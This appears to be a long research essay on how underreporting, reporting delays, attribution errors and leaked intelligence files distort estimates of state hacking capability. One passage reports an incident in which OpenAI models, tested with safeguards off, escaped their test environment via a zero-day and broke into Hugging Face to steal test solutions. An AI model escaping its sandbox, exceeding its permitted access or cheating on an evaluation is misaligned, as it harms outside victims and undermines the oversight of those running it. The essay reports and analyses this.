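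These figures depend heavily on whether the chosen events affect only one of the two probabilities. The pandemic, for example, may have increased online crime, but it may also have changed how readily companies went to the police. The researchers run a statistical check for this, but they acknowledge that the assumption rests on theory, because nobody observes the true number of crimes. Also, most of the recorded incidents are fraud, which has little in common with espionage.

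The estimates differ widely between types of crime. In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) matched three lists of victims and estimated that there were about 138 ransomware attacks on large Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022, of which 57, or 41 percent, were on at least one list. The studies define a recorded case differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But if someone borrowed a value of *d* to estimate the actual number of state breaches from 12 known ones, they would get about 29 with the Dutch figure and 4,000 or more with the one from St. Gallen.

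### Trends and comparisons

Calculating a trend doesn't require knowing *d*, as long as *d* stays constant. If a third of breaches always became public, a doubling of known breaches would mean a doubling of actual ones. But *d* does change. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, note that rigorous studies of breach trends contradict each other, and suspect that the databases these studies use are one reason. New laws force companies to report more, the media pay more attention, and database maintainers add new sources. Any of these makes the count rise even if the number of breaches stays the same.

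The delay before a breach becomes known has the opposite effect. Suppose there are 100 breaches every year, of which 40 become known in the year they happen, 70 by the end of the next year and 90 by the end of the year after that. A list compiled at the end of 2026 would contain 90 breaches from 2024, 70 from 2025 and 40 from 2026. Breaches would seem to be falling quickly, although the number each year had stayed the same. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) describes this false decline in databases of publicly reported incidents and finds that the delays differ between industries.

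A researcher who knows the usual delays can correct for them. In the example, 40 percent of breaches become known in the first year, so the 40 known breaches from 2026 imply a total of 40 / 0.4 = 100. Insurers have long used this kind of calculation to estimate claims that customers have yet to file. Avanzi and colleagues applied it to breach notices from the attorneys general of eight American states. They chose these notices because each state's reporting rules are known and fairly stable, and the notices give the dates of both the breach and the report. The corrected number of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and rose afterwards in all eight states. The delays had been getting longer, so an analyst who assumed a fixed delay would have underestimated the number of breaches in the most recent years.

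Like published dwell times, the correction uses only breaches that eventually became known, so it can't add those that never will. The notices also cover breaches of personal data, not of weapon designs or model weights. Breaches may well have risen after 2020, but that finding doesn't show a trend in state espionage.

Comparisons fail when *d* differs between the groups compared. Suppose ten companies with good monitoring and 20 with poor monitoring each suffer one breach. If 60 percent of breaches in the first group become known and 20 percent in the second, the public hears of six breaches at the well-monitored companies and four at the others, so the well-monitored group looks worse even though it had half as many breaches.

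Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, found such a difference between state and non-state attackers. He took datasets of attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) and added the date of each attack and the date the media first reported it. He then used survival models to estimate how long an attack stays hidden. The delay depended on who the attacker was and on whether the attack stole information, altered it or made a system unavailable.

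Oppenheimer argues that the attacks still missing from the record probably resemble those that took longest to surface. If so, the missing attacks are less likely than the known ones to come from non-state attackers or to have knocked systems offline, and published counts understate how active states are relative to criminals. The assumption is reasonable but impossible to check, since an attack that stays hidden forever may differ even from one that stayed hidden for ten years. Oppenheimer also doubts whether researchers can measure restraint, because a government that seems to be holding back may be carrying out attacks that nobody has reported.

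### What a single case can establish

A list of known breaches can show that a kind of breach is possible, no matter how many cases are missing from the list. The worm Agent.btz got into the Pentagon's classified network, so malicious software can get into a classified military network. This would be true however many other attacks on such networks had failed or had succeeded unnoticed. One genuine case is enough, even if people selected it because it was dramatic.

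An error in the account of a breach can invalidate a claim that rests on that case alone, but it barely changes a rate based on 500 cases. To claim that a state has beaten a certain defense, we have to know that the attacker worked for a state and that the defense was in place and switched on. If an intruder used a password that the company forgot to change, the case shows that companies make this mistake, but it shows little about what happens when they do change their passwords.

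One breach of a classified network proves that this level of protection has failed, but the same attack might not work after the owner fixes the weakness. One success is also compatible with almost any success rate above zero. If a state got into one air-gapped network after 200 attempts, it would be true that states can get into air-gapped networks, even though those networks had stopped nearly every attempt.

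A list of known breaches cannot show that nobody has ever beaten a certain defense, because a single undiscovered breach would make that claim false. The clean records of Lockdown Mode and Google's security keys therefore cover only known attacks.

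## How does uncertain attribution distort estimates of state capability?

Every entry on a list of state breaches depends on attribution, and investigators may mistakenly attribute a criminal's breach to a state or a state's breach to a criminal. These errors affect how capable states look as well as how many breaches they seem to have carried out. For example, if investigators recognize states mainly by their skill, the list will contain mostly skillful attacks, and readers will overestimate how often states attack that way.

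### From traces to a culprit

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as work on three levels:

1. *Technical: how did the intruder do it?* Investigators collect traces such as server addresses, pieces of code, language settings and the hours at which the intruder was active.
2. *Operational: what kind of attacker was it?* Analysts combine the traces with other information and compare several explanations. They ask what preparation the attack required, whether an insider helped, and what was happening politically at the time.
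3. *Strategic: who was responsible, and why?* Senior analysts and officials question the earlier findings and reach a judgment.

The answers usually get less certain from one level to the next. Investigators can tell from a log which flaw an intruder used, but they can rarely work out a motive from code.

Many of the traces are also easy to fake. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014, they noted that activity on the hackers' servers dropped at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends, matching business hours in Shanghai. Hackers elsewhere could work the same hours to appear Chinese. The developers of Careto, a spying program that Kaspersky exposed the same year, left Spanish slang in their files, but someone who didn't speak Spanish could have planted it with a Spanish speaker's help. Investigators still use such clues because faking all of them consistently is much harder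 than faking one.

Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence for attribution generally came from an operator's mistake or failure to think about what traces a method would leave. They expect better attackers to take longer to identify. The state operations with the firmest public attribution may therefore be the more careless ones. Attribution also depends on the amount of damage, since a company that has lost nothing obvious may not pay for an investigation into who broke in.

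### A group, a government and an order

"China did it" can combine three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One group carried out several intrusions | Shared servers, code or habits | Who the members are |
| The group belongs to a government | A member's identity or workplace, intercepted messages | Whether this operation was official |
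| The government ordered the operation | Orders, or a source who knows of them | How much of its capability the government used |

CrowdStrike's 2014 report on a group it calls Putter Panda linked several breaches to a Chinese army unit. One of its researchers noticed the nickname "cpyy" in the breaches, and registration data connected the nickname to a man called Chen Ping. His online photo album had a folder named "office", with pictures of military hats and buildings. The researcher matched the buildings to the unit's headquarters in Shanghai, though the photographs can't show who chose the targets. Rid and Buchanan find the link convincing, but they report that two other leading firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, are more skeptical of research into individual hackers.

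Investigators who expect a certain culprit may assume that a state directed the attackers without evidence that it did. Rid and Buchanan imagine that Saudi officials trace the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to a few local Shia activists. The officials might be tempted to assume, even without evidence, that Iran had given the activists the job. The attack would then be listed as Iran's, and readers would take the work of a few activists as a measure of what the Iranian state can do.

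Professional investigators of these attacks often stop short of naming a country. *Advanced Persistent Threats*, a doctoral dissertation (Saha, 2025), reports on interviews with 15 of them. The interviewees first separate targeted attacks from ordinary malware, then connect incidents by the attackers' methods. Naming a country is often desirable, but they give it lower priority because of the geopolitical complications. Knowing the methods helps them anticipate the attacker's next move, regardless of which government is behind it.

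Even connecting incidents to a group is harder than the groups' memorable names suggest. Saha and her colleagues examined the profiles of hacking groups in two widely used public databases, MITRE ATT&CK and Malpedia. After they combined the two and added details from threat reports, 64 percent of the groups still had no technique, tool or exploited flaw that set them apart. This may be partly because the databases' profiles are often sparse and favor famous groups. A security firm with private data might be able to tell many of these groups apart, but an outsider who reads that an attack "matches the methods" of a certain group can't assume that it matches no others.

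### What happens to "likely"

Intelligence analysts have long used estimative language, words that express how probable they think a judgment is. Rid and Buchanan urge governments and security firms to do the same when they name an attacker. Under U.S. intelligence agencies' standard, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. "High confidence" separately describes the quality of the sources and reasoning.

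Words like "likely" tend to disappear when somebody compiles a list of breaches. Suppose ten breaches each have a 70 percent chance of being a state's work. We should expect three of the ten attributions to be wrong, but a compiler who leaves out "likely" will count ten state breaches.

Readers may infer an attribution that an official never stated. In a speech in October 2012, US defense secretary Leon Panetta described the attack on Saudi Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, said that Iran was making a concerted effort to use cyberspace to its advantage. As Rid and Buchanan point out, he never explicitly connected Iran to the attack, but the international press widely took the speech as an accusation.

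### How investigators get misled

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted computer systems at the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer and found similarities to the tools of several countries' hackers. The most specific clue was a header, a hidden record of how a program was built, which matched one from the North Korean group Lazarus. Kaspersky showed that the header didn't fit the rest of the program, so somebody had probably copied it to frame Lazarus. In 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack. If the forgery had worked, analysts would have counted a Russian operation as evidence of North Korea's capability.

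Turla, a group Western governments connect to Russian intelligence, misled investigators by using another country's equipment. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that it had taken over tools and servers belonging to Iranian hackers, who almost certainly didn't know. Turla used the Iranians' access to put its own software on computers they had already broken into. An investigator who followed the traffic would have reached an Iranian server. The case also makes it hard to say whose capability a breach demonstrates, because Turla reached these victims by breaking into the systems of the Iranians who had already got past the victims' defenses.

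Copied tools cause similar confusion. Equation Group is the security industry's name for hackers widely believed to work for the NSA. Symantec found that APT3, a Chinese group, had used variants of Equation Group tools before the Shadow Brokers published them in 2017. Lechtik and Grossman (2019), in *UPSynergy*, took apart APT3's version and concluded that the group had probably rebuilt an American exploit from recorded network traffic. They suspect that APT3 was monitoring a Chinese computer when the NSA attacked it. Their evidence includes the following:

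- APT3's program contained fixed values where each new connection should have had its own, as if somebody had copied them from a recording. It also contained unused fragments that looked like leftovers from the same source.
- To make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows, APT3 found and used a zero-day of its own. The NSA had already solved this problem another way, so the group would hardly have needed to do so if it had owned the NSA's tool.
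- The program installed what seems to be the NSA's own DoublePulsar backdoor, hidden inside layers of APT3's encryption.

Before the leak, an investigator who unwrapped that backdoor and knew where it came from would have had good reason to blame the United States. One who correctly identified APT3 could instead have overestimated the group by assuming it had developed an NSA-quality exploit itself. Lechtik and Grossman think copying took a fraction of the resources needed to develop one from nothing. But copying still took considerable skill, and APT3's zero-day made part of the attack simpler than the American original.

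An intelligence service can also steal what another service has stolen. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Costin Raiu, then both at Kaspersky, examined this in a 2017 paper on "fourth-party collection". One service may intercept files as another sends them home, or break into the server where they arrive. If investigators later find that the second thief has the files, they may wrongly conclude that it breached the victim's network. In one of the paper's cases, somebody had altered the control panel of a Russian-speaking group, Crouching Yeti, so that it pointed to an address in China. The researchers thought the address was probably a false trail and couldn't tell who had left it.

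Sometimes the public gets no agreed answer at all, as with the question of who built fast16.

### "Too sophisticated for anyone but a state"

The skill an attack required is a legitimate clue to who carried it out. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant and used four or five zero-days. They also had to test the program, which would have required centrifuges of the same type that were expensive and hard to get. Rid and Buchanan argue that these requirements ruled out non-state attackers and most governments. Much of their argument rests on access to rare equipment and secret information, which is better evidence of a state than clever programming alone.

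If an analyst attributes an attack to a state only because it was sophisticated, it is circular to cite that attack as proof of how sophisticated states are. The analyst would have attributed an equally skilled attack by anyone else to a state too, so we learn nothing about states from it. To avoid this, we can ask whether the attribution would survive without the argument from skill. Evidence such as an intercepted order or an officer's photo album would still count.

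In July 2026 the public got a rare chance to compare a victim's guess about a highly skilled intruder with the intruder's actual identity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack on the AI platform that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, but it did not know which AI model had powered the agent or, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, who was responsible.

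Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. It had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models used a zero-day to get out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

Delangue (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that day that the company had suspected the attack "might have come from a frontier lab, given the sophistication of the agent". The agent's sophistication had thus suggested the right kind of culprit, but not which lab. However, he said this only after OpenAI had come forward. The disclosure of 16 July had left open whether the agent ran on a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or on one that anybody could download.

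Some of the clues in the Hugging Face intrusion also fit a spy. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that the intruder looked through cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human attacker could sell. An investigator who saw unknown flaws, stolen credentials and no interest in money might reasonably have suspected an intelligence service. Few investigators would have considered the explanation Hugging Face now believes, which is that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test (quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

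The attack may also have needed less labor than its sophistication suggested. Unnamed people familiar with it told Business Standard that a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks to do something similar, and that the models took hours. One person working for several weeks falls in OC2, RAND's second-lowest category of attacker capability. However, OpenAI says its models used a substantial amount of computing power just to reach the internet.

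OpenAI didn't immediately know it was responsible for the intrusion. Willison, a software developer who compiled a timeline from a video about the incident, writes that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them in the attack. If OpenAI had not investigated its own tests, or had kept quiet, the public might still not know who was behind a highly skilled intrusion.

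Even a confession leaves some questions about responsibility open. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models broke into Hugging Face, but people still disagree about how far anyone told them to. OpenAI says the models chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that the models were following instructions and that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says in the same article that the models seem to have carried out the hack by themselves.

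The case shows that a private company's software can do things that an analyst might have expected only from a state. As such software spreads, the skill shown in an attack will become weaker evidence that a government was involved. The case is not an example of false attribution, though, because nobody in these accounts publicly blamed a state.

### Twenty labels, eight of them wrong

Suppose there are 100 intrusions, and top-tier state attackers carried out 20 of them. Analysts recognize 60 percent of those, and they mistakenly give the same label to 10 percent of the other 80:

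| | Real number | Labeled "top-tier state" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier state intrusions | 20 | 12 |
| Other intrusions | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

The analysts label 20 intrusions as top-tier. Eight of those labels are wrong, but the analysts also fail to label eight real top-tier intrusions, so their total is correct. Someone who checked only the total would not notice either kind of error.

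The effect on apparent capability depends on which intrusions they mislabel. Say that half of the 20 top-tier intrusions used a zero-day, as did ten of the other 80. The analysts could arrive at their 12 correct and eight incorrect labels in different ways:

| How analysts assign the labels | Zero-days among the 12 correct labels | Zero-days among the 8 wrong labels | Apparent share with a zero-day |
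|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the method used | 6 | 1 | 35% |
| They treat a zero-day as the mark of a state | 10 | 8 | 90% |
| They mostly recognize states that use familiar tools | 2 | 0 | 10% |

The real share is 50 percent in every row. In the first row, the group includes weaker attackers, which makes top-tier states look less capable. In the second, which illustrates the circular argument, states seem to use zero-days almost every time. The third row could arise if analysts identify states mainly by their mistakes and old habits, and so label the best operations "unknown". The real record probably contains some of each effect, and we can't tell from the labels which is larger.

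The rarer top-tier intrusions are, the larger the share of top-tier labels that are wrong. If they made up 50 of 1,000 intrusions, analysts with the same error rates would label 30 of them correctly and mislabel 95 of the other 950 as top-tier. About three quarters of the top-tier labels would then be wrong. Top-priority state operations are rare, so this problem matters most for the attackers the pessimists have in mind.

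If we knew how often analysts make each kind of error, we could work backward from the labels. With *T* top-tier intrusions among the 100, the expected number of labels is:

labels = 0.6 × *T* + 0.1 × (100 − *T*)

Twenty labels give *T* = 20. If analysts mislabeled only 5 percent of the other intrusions, the same 20 labels would imply about 27 top-tier intrusions, and at 15 percent they would imply about 11. At 20 percent they would imply none, because false labels alone could account for all 20. Measuring these error rates would require a set of intrusions whose culprits we know, and confessions like OpenAI's are too rare to provide one.

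### What governments can see

Defenders of official attributions reply that governments make fewer of these mistakes than outsiders do because they have secret sources. The investigation of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions at the Pentagon, NASA, universities and other institutions, is decent evidence for this. American investigators discovered the intrusions in 1998, and the FBI was overwhelmed at first. Early the next year a Pentagon task force joined in and added intercepted communications and human sources to the digital traces. It also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, who interviewed former members of the investigation, these other sources allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can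 gather enough information to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

A private firm independently confirmed part of what US intelligence reportedly concluded about Olympic Destroyer. About two weeks after the opening ceremony, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence blamed Russian military spies who had tried to make the attack look North Korean. In March, Kaspersky published its evidence of the forged header, which showed that somebody had planted a North Korean clue. The public still relies heavily on governments for the claim that the culprits were Russian military spies.

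Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, agrees that states have become better at attribution and adds that much significant cyber activity has been attributed. This doesn't tell us how many of the attributions are correct. Secret evidence also improves the public record only if the government holding it publishes its conclusion.

Governments that accuse another state may still withhold their evidence. The 2014 indictment of five Chinese army officers described the victims and stolen files in unusual detail but included very little forensic evidence. Mandiant's report on the same army unit, published 15 months earlier, had included more. Outsiders can seldom test the secret part of a government's case unless the government's own files leak, though it is still reasonable to trust a formal charge against named officers more than a firm's first guess from a piece of code.

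## What do leaked intelligence documents show about state capability?

Documents from the attacker's side can reveal intrusions that no victim noticed. A hacking service's count of the computers it controls would include those whose owners never suspected anything. The service also knows which of its attacks failed. A complete log of one service's operations, with the target and outcome of every attempt, would settle much of the argument about whether anyone can keep a state out.

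No public log records how often state attacks succeed. The leaks consist of budgets, product catalogs, programmers' notes, contracts, sales brochures, office chats and university records. The people who wrote them were not trying to measure success rates, so readers have to work out what conclusions each document can support.

### Questions to ask of a leaked document

1. *Is it authentic?* Outsiders can compare it with facts that a forger would be unlikely to know. A leaker can also slip a few false pages into a genuine collection, so one confirmed file doesn't vouch for the rest.

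2. *Why did somebody write it?* A budget request has to justify spending, and a brochure has to win customers. Both give the writer a reason to exaggerate. An engineer's note to a colleague is usually more candid.

3. *Does it record plans or results?* A list of targets is a plan. Readers easily mistake it for a list of victims.

4. *Does it mention failures?* If this kind of document never would, their absence tells us nothing.

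5. *How old is it?* Leaks often come out years after somebody wrote the documents.

6. *Who chose what to release?* The leaker makes a selection, and journalists may then make another.

The main leaks give quite different answers:

| Leak | Purpose of the documents | Period | Who chose what came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence budget (2013) | To request and allocate money | Figures for 2008 to 2013 | Edward Snowden, then journalists |
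| NSA hardware catalog (2013) | To offer tools to the NSA's own hackers | 2008–2009 | An unknown source, then journalists |
| Vault 7 (2017) | To help CIA programmers and users of their tools | Mostly 2013–2016 | A former CIA programmer, then WikiLeaks |
| Vulkan Files (2023) | To specify products for Russian state customers | 2016–2020 | An unknown source, then journalists |
| i-Soon files (2024) | To sell hacking services and run the office | Includes chats from 2023 | An unknown person who posted them online |
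| Bauman files (2026) | To run a military department at a university | Includes records from 2023 and 2024 | Unknown |

### The American budget

US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to a classified budget that Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to the Washington Post. Gellman and Nakashima (2013), in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show*, report that nearly three quarters of these were against top-priority targets, which former officials said included Iran, Russia, China, North Korea and nuclear proliferation.

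The figure of 231 counts offensive operations, which US agencies define as those meant to manipulate, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information or computers. Getting into a network to spy on it is a separate category, "exploitation", so 231 is not the number of break-ins. The definition comes from a presidential directive of October 2012, and the 2011 count may have used a slightly different one. If it used the same one, a quiet theft of model weights would not have been counted. The figure also doesn't show how many operations achieved their aim, and the budget gave few other details about them.

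The spying figures come from a program called GENIE. Its operators broke into foreign networks and left implants, hidden software or hardware that let them come back later. The number of implants rose from 21,252 in 2008 to 68,975 in 2011, and the budget projected at least 85,000 by the end of 2013. Many were in routers and firewalls, because access to one such device can give access to hundreds or thousands of others. The operators also altered system logs to hide what they had done, which helps explain why victims miss so many intrusions.

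In 2011 the NSA's GENIE program made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines it had already got into, or 12 percent. That figure reflects how many implants the NSA could operate, not how often its break-ins succeeded. Even with a staff of 1,870, it had too few people to operate the rest by hand. An automated system called TURBINE was supposed to manage "potentially millions of implants", but this was a planned capacity, not the number in place.

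GENIE's budget for fiscal 2013 was $651.7 million. RAND's highest attacker category, OC5, allows up to $1 billion for a single operation, which is more than GENIE's entire budget for a year and a half. Other American agencies also had hacking budgets, an OC5 operation can spread its costs over several years, and spending has probably grown since 2013. The figures still fit RAND's view that states rarely mount such operations. GENIE's tens of thousands of implants are not evidence that the NSA put its full resources behind each one.

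The budget lists Iran, North Korea, China and Russia as the "most challenging targets" to penetrate, both by hacking and by other ways of collecting intelligence, so the NSA found some targets harder than others. But an agency that wants more money has a reason to stress how hard its job is, and the published figures don't show how often the NSA got into the networks it found hardest.

### The hardware catalog

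In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published 49 pages of a spying equipment catalog compiled by ANT, a division of the NSA. The source was probably not Edward Snowden, though people often count the catalog among his files. According to *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014), the catalog showed that the agency already had ways into many kinds of electronic device.

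The catalog is good evidence of the effort and money the NSA put into its tools. One item, a bugging device that looked like an ordinary USB plug and sent data by radio, cost over $1 million for a pack of 50, according to Transcend Media Service's *NSA's Secret Toolbox*, a reprint of Der Spiegel's reporting. That is more than $20,000 each, twice the whole budget of an operation in OC2, RAND's second-lowest category. The same article says that hardware implants from the catalog had evidently helped the NSA tap encrypted faxes, so at least some of the equipment was used.

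A catalog can also make an agency look more capable than it was. One entry described software for taking data from an iPhone, including its location and the sound from its microphone. In 2008 an agent had to have the phone in hand to install it. The NSA planned to pursue remote installation "for a future release". A reader who missed that line would think the agency could already install the software remotely.

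Some of the intended targets weren't hardened. The NSA gave the computers in an internet café as an example target for IRATEMONK, a hard drive implant, according to The Register (2013). Western Digital, which made some of the affected drives, said it knew nothing about the implants and had not helped develop them. Both this statement and the catalog could be true, since the NSA may not have needed the company's help.

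According to a passage from Der Spiegel in La Quadrature du Net's *Catalog Reveals NSA Has Back Doors for Numerous Devices*, ANT's specialists stepped in when the NSA's usual hacking methods weren't enough. So the usual methods did sometimes fail, and a defender who had stopped the first attempt might then have faced a second one through their hardware.

The most important evidence for hardened networks is about intercepted deliveries. According to a report quoted by Statewatch, the NSA could divert a laptop on its way to a customer, add an implant in a secret workshop and send the laptop on. An air gap doesn't prevent this, because the computers on an isolated network still have to be bought. An implant inside such a network would still need a way to send data out, and the radio plugs were made for that purpose. Gellman and Nakashima report that American operatives abroad also placed hardware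 by hand, though they installed implants remotely far more often.

### Vault 7

WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of documents from the CIA's hacking division, in March 2017. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking the material, so there is little doubt that it is genuine.

Much of Vault 7 consists of manuals and programmers' notes. They show how a tool was supposed to work in more detail than a budget or a catalog can. A set of tools called Brutal Kangaroo, for example, was for getting into air-gapped networks, in roughly these steps:

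1. The attacker infects a computer that belongs to the target organization and is connected to the internet.
2. Malware on that computer infects any USB drive that somebody plugs into it.
3. An employee carries the drive to the isolated network and plugs it in there.
4. The malware spreads to the isolated computers, and can collect data for a later USB drive to carry out.

The manual shows that the CIA took air gaps seriously enough to develop a way across them. It also shows that a defender could break the chain at step 3 by making sure nobody can bring a USB drive from one network to the other. A manual can't show how often the attack got that far, or how many networks the CIA gave up on.

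### The Vulkan Files

NTC Vulkan is a Moscow software company with approval for classified work. Russian military veterans founded it in 2010. In 2023 journalists published reports on thousands of pages from its projects. The security researcher Joe Slowik points out in a talk on the files that outsiders rarely see how a state orders and develops its hacking tools.

According to SecurityWeek, the papers show that Vulkan worked for Russian intelligence services, including the military unit behind Sandworm, a group known for destructive attacks. The work included two sets of tools, Scan-V and Amesit, and a training program called Krystal-2V.

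Analysts were fairly sure the leaked Vulkan documents were genuine. Dragos' *Analyzing the Russian Vulkan Files Leak for Impacts to ICS/OT Operations* expresses moderate confidence that somebody leaked or stole them from a Russian contracting repository. LevelBlue's *Analyzing the NTC Vulkan Leak* can't confirm that they are genuine but finds the details consistent across the documents.

It is much less clear what the tools could do in practice. LevelBlue describes what they would allow Russian specialists to do "if fully developed". Mandiant, as quoted by Security Affairs, found no evidence of how or when anyone could use them. Dragos thinks it unlikely that they were only for testing or training, and says some modules could cause damage at railways and petrochemical plants. These views are compatible, because a customer may well intend to use tools its contractor hasn't finished.

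A contract or specification shows what the customer wanted and was willing to pay for, but the delivered product can be quite different. The Vulkan Files are therefore good evidence of Russian intentions and of how the military and private companies divide the work, and weak evidence that the finished tools could beat a well-defended network.

### The i-Soon files

In February 2024 somebody posted over 500 files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the police, intelligence services and military, on the code-sharing site GitHub. An early analysis, SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, left open whether they were authentic. Two i-Soon employees soon told the Associated Press that the leak was real, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) matched an internet address in the staff's chats to a server linked to earlier attacks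 on Tibetans' phones. A year later the Justice Department (2025) charged i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers.

These files come closer than the others to a record of results. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that many of them list the access i-Soon gained in each intrusion and the types of data it found, but not the stolen data itself. Recorded Future counted victims in at least 22 countries. A list of intrusions leaves out the organizations i-Soon couldn't get into, so even these documents can't be used to calculate its success rate.

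The leaked documents also show how easily an organization named on a list can be counted as breached. SentinelOne included NATO among the organizations that i-Soon appeared to have compromised. Recorded Future, which published a month after the leak, found the references to NATO, the United States and the United Kingdom too ambiguous to tell whether they were victims, targets or something else. Someone compiling a list of breaches from SentinelOne's analysis alone would have included NATO.

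i-Soon's prices suggest that some of its operations cost far less than the $10 million that RAND allows for OC4, a leading service's standard operation. i-Soon earned $55,000 for collecting data from Vietnam's economy ministry and less for other ministries. According to Fortune (2025), US officials said it charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. These prices may differ from i-Soon's costs, because a company can sell at a loss or reuse one tool for many customers. Still, a business that charges $75,000 for an inbox is unlikely to spend millions getting into it.

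The leaked i-Soon chats show employees complaining about low pay, gambling on mahjong and hoping for jobs elsewhere. One employee hacked a university that wasn't on the target list, and his supervisor dismissed it as an accident. According to the indictment, i-Soon's hackers sometimes broke into organizations on their own initiative and then tried to sell what they obtained to the government. The company's tools included a spying device disguised as a power bank, but SentinelOne found none of them surprising.

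This picture may be skewed, because SentinelOne thinks the leaker chose the files to embarrass i-Soon, and someone with that aim would leave out the company's most impressive work. The technical overlaps that Recorded Future found are harder to attribute to the leaker's motive. Recorded Future concluded that three hacking groups, which analysts had tracked separately because their methods differed, were probably teams inside i-Soon. One of them, RedHotel, was among the most prominent Chinese state-sponsored groups, mainly because it was so active and had targets all over the world, so a group can evidently become prominent in threat reports without being its country's most skilled.

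The i-Soon files support the claim that a state can buy access to many ministries for the price of a car. The company didn't need extraordinary methods because many of its victims were not especially well defended.

### A Russian training program

The leak of 2026 with the most thorough public analysis concerns Bauman Moscow State Technical University. DomainTools' *University Leak Exposes Russia’s Military Cyber Training Pipeline* (2026) examines 1,600 files from the university's Department No. 4, which trains officers for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and other parts of the General Staff. DomainTools checked the hidden data in the files, such as user names, servers and folder structures, and found it consistent with the university's systems. Several newspapers had also examined the documents. Nobody has established who took them.

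The department had about 250 students across six years of study and planned to admit 86 in 2024. Students learned to attack passwords and servers, write malware and defend military systems. Close to half were in a track for planning and using cyber operations as part of wider military action. DomainTools concludes that Russia was training a broad workforce, not just a few elite hackers.

Some graduates went to the units behind the hacking groups APT28 and Sandworm. Schneier (2026), in *Leaked Russian Cyber-Operations Training Materials*, quotes a warning that these postings don't prove that any particular graduate took part in an operation. The leak is strong evidence that the GRU can replace hackers who retire or are indicted by another country, but it isn't evidence about what its hackers can break into.

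### Why the American and contractor files look so different

The American files suggest an enormous organization that can tamper with equipment before it reaches the customer. The contractor files show unhappy employees, unfinished products and familiar techniques. This contrast does not by itself show that the United States is far ahead of Russia and China.

Some of the difference is probably real. GENIE had a staff of 1,870, while i-Soon had about 70 people to carry out attacks, according to heise online's *I-S00N leak*, which summarizes an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service. But that compares a national program with one company, which Recorded Future describes as relatively small and one of many similar contractors.

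The contrast between the leaks may also reflect the kind of document, since GENIE's figures come from a budget request and the salary complaints at i-Soon come from office chats. An NSA office chat might be as embarrassing as i-Soon's, and a Chinese intelligence budget might contain figures as large as GENIE's. To compare the countries fairly, we would need the same kinds of document from each.

The contractor files are especially weak evidence about a state's best unit. A government has good reasons to keep its most valuable operations inside its own services, where fewer people know about them and nobody has to advertise. It can send cheaper, less sensitive work to companies that compete on price. This is not a strict rule, since Vulkan worked for the unit behind Sandworm. But a contractor's weaknesses don't show how good that unit's own hackers are, and the units that protect their secrets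 best are the least likely to have their files leaked.

### Why large numbers don't give a success rate

Suppose a service attacks 10,000 ordinary networks and 20 hardened ones in a year, and gets into 90 percent of the ordinary ones. Here is what its annual report would look like if it nearly always failed against hardened networks, and if it nearly always succeeded:

| Success rate against hardened networks | Ordinary networks breached | Hardened networks breached | Total breached | Overall success rate |
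|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 1 | 9,001 | 89.8% |
| 95% | 9,000 | 19 | 9,019 | 90.0% |

The totals differ by only 18 networks out of about 9,000, so a reader who saw only the total could not tell whether hardened networks were nearly safe or nearly defenseless. GENIE's implant count is even less helpful because it is a number of machines and doesn't show how many networks the NSA tried to get into. More leaks of this kind would improve our estimate of how much hacking a state does, but they would add little to what we know about the 20 networks that matter most here.

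Two kinds of document would help: an intelligence service's list of hardened targets with the outcome for each, including those it abandoned, and a review of a failed operation that explains what stopped it. Even a handful of such reviews could show which defenses worked, but a leaker who wants to expose surveillance or embarrass an employer has little reason to look for them. The NSA's list of foreign hacking operations doesn't help here because it records traces of other countries' tools, not the outcomes of attacks.

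### Do old leaks understate what states can do now?

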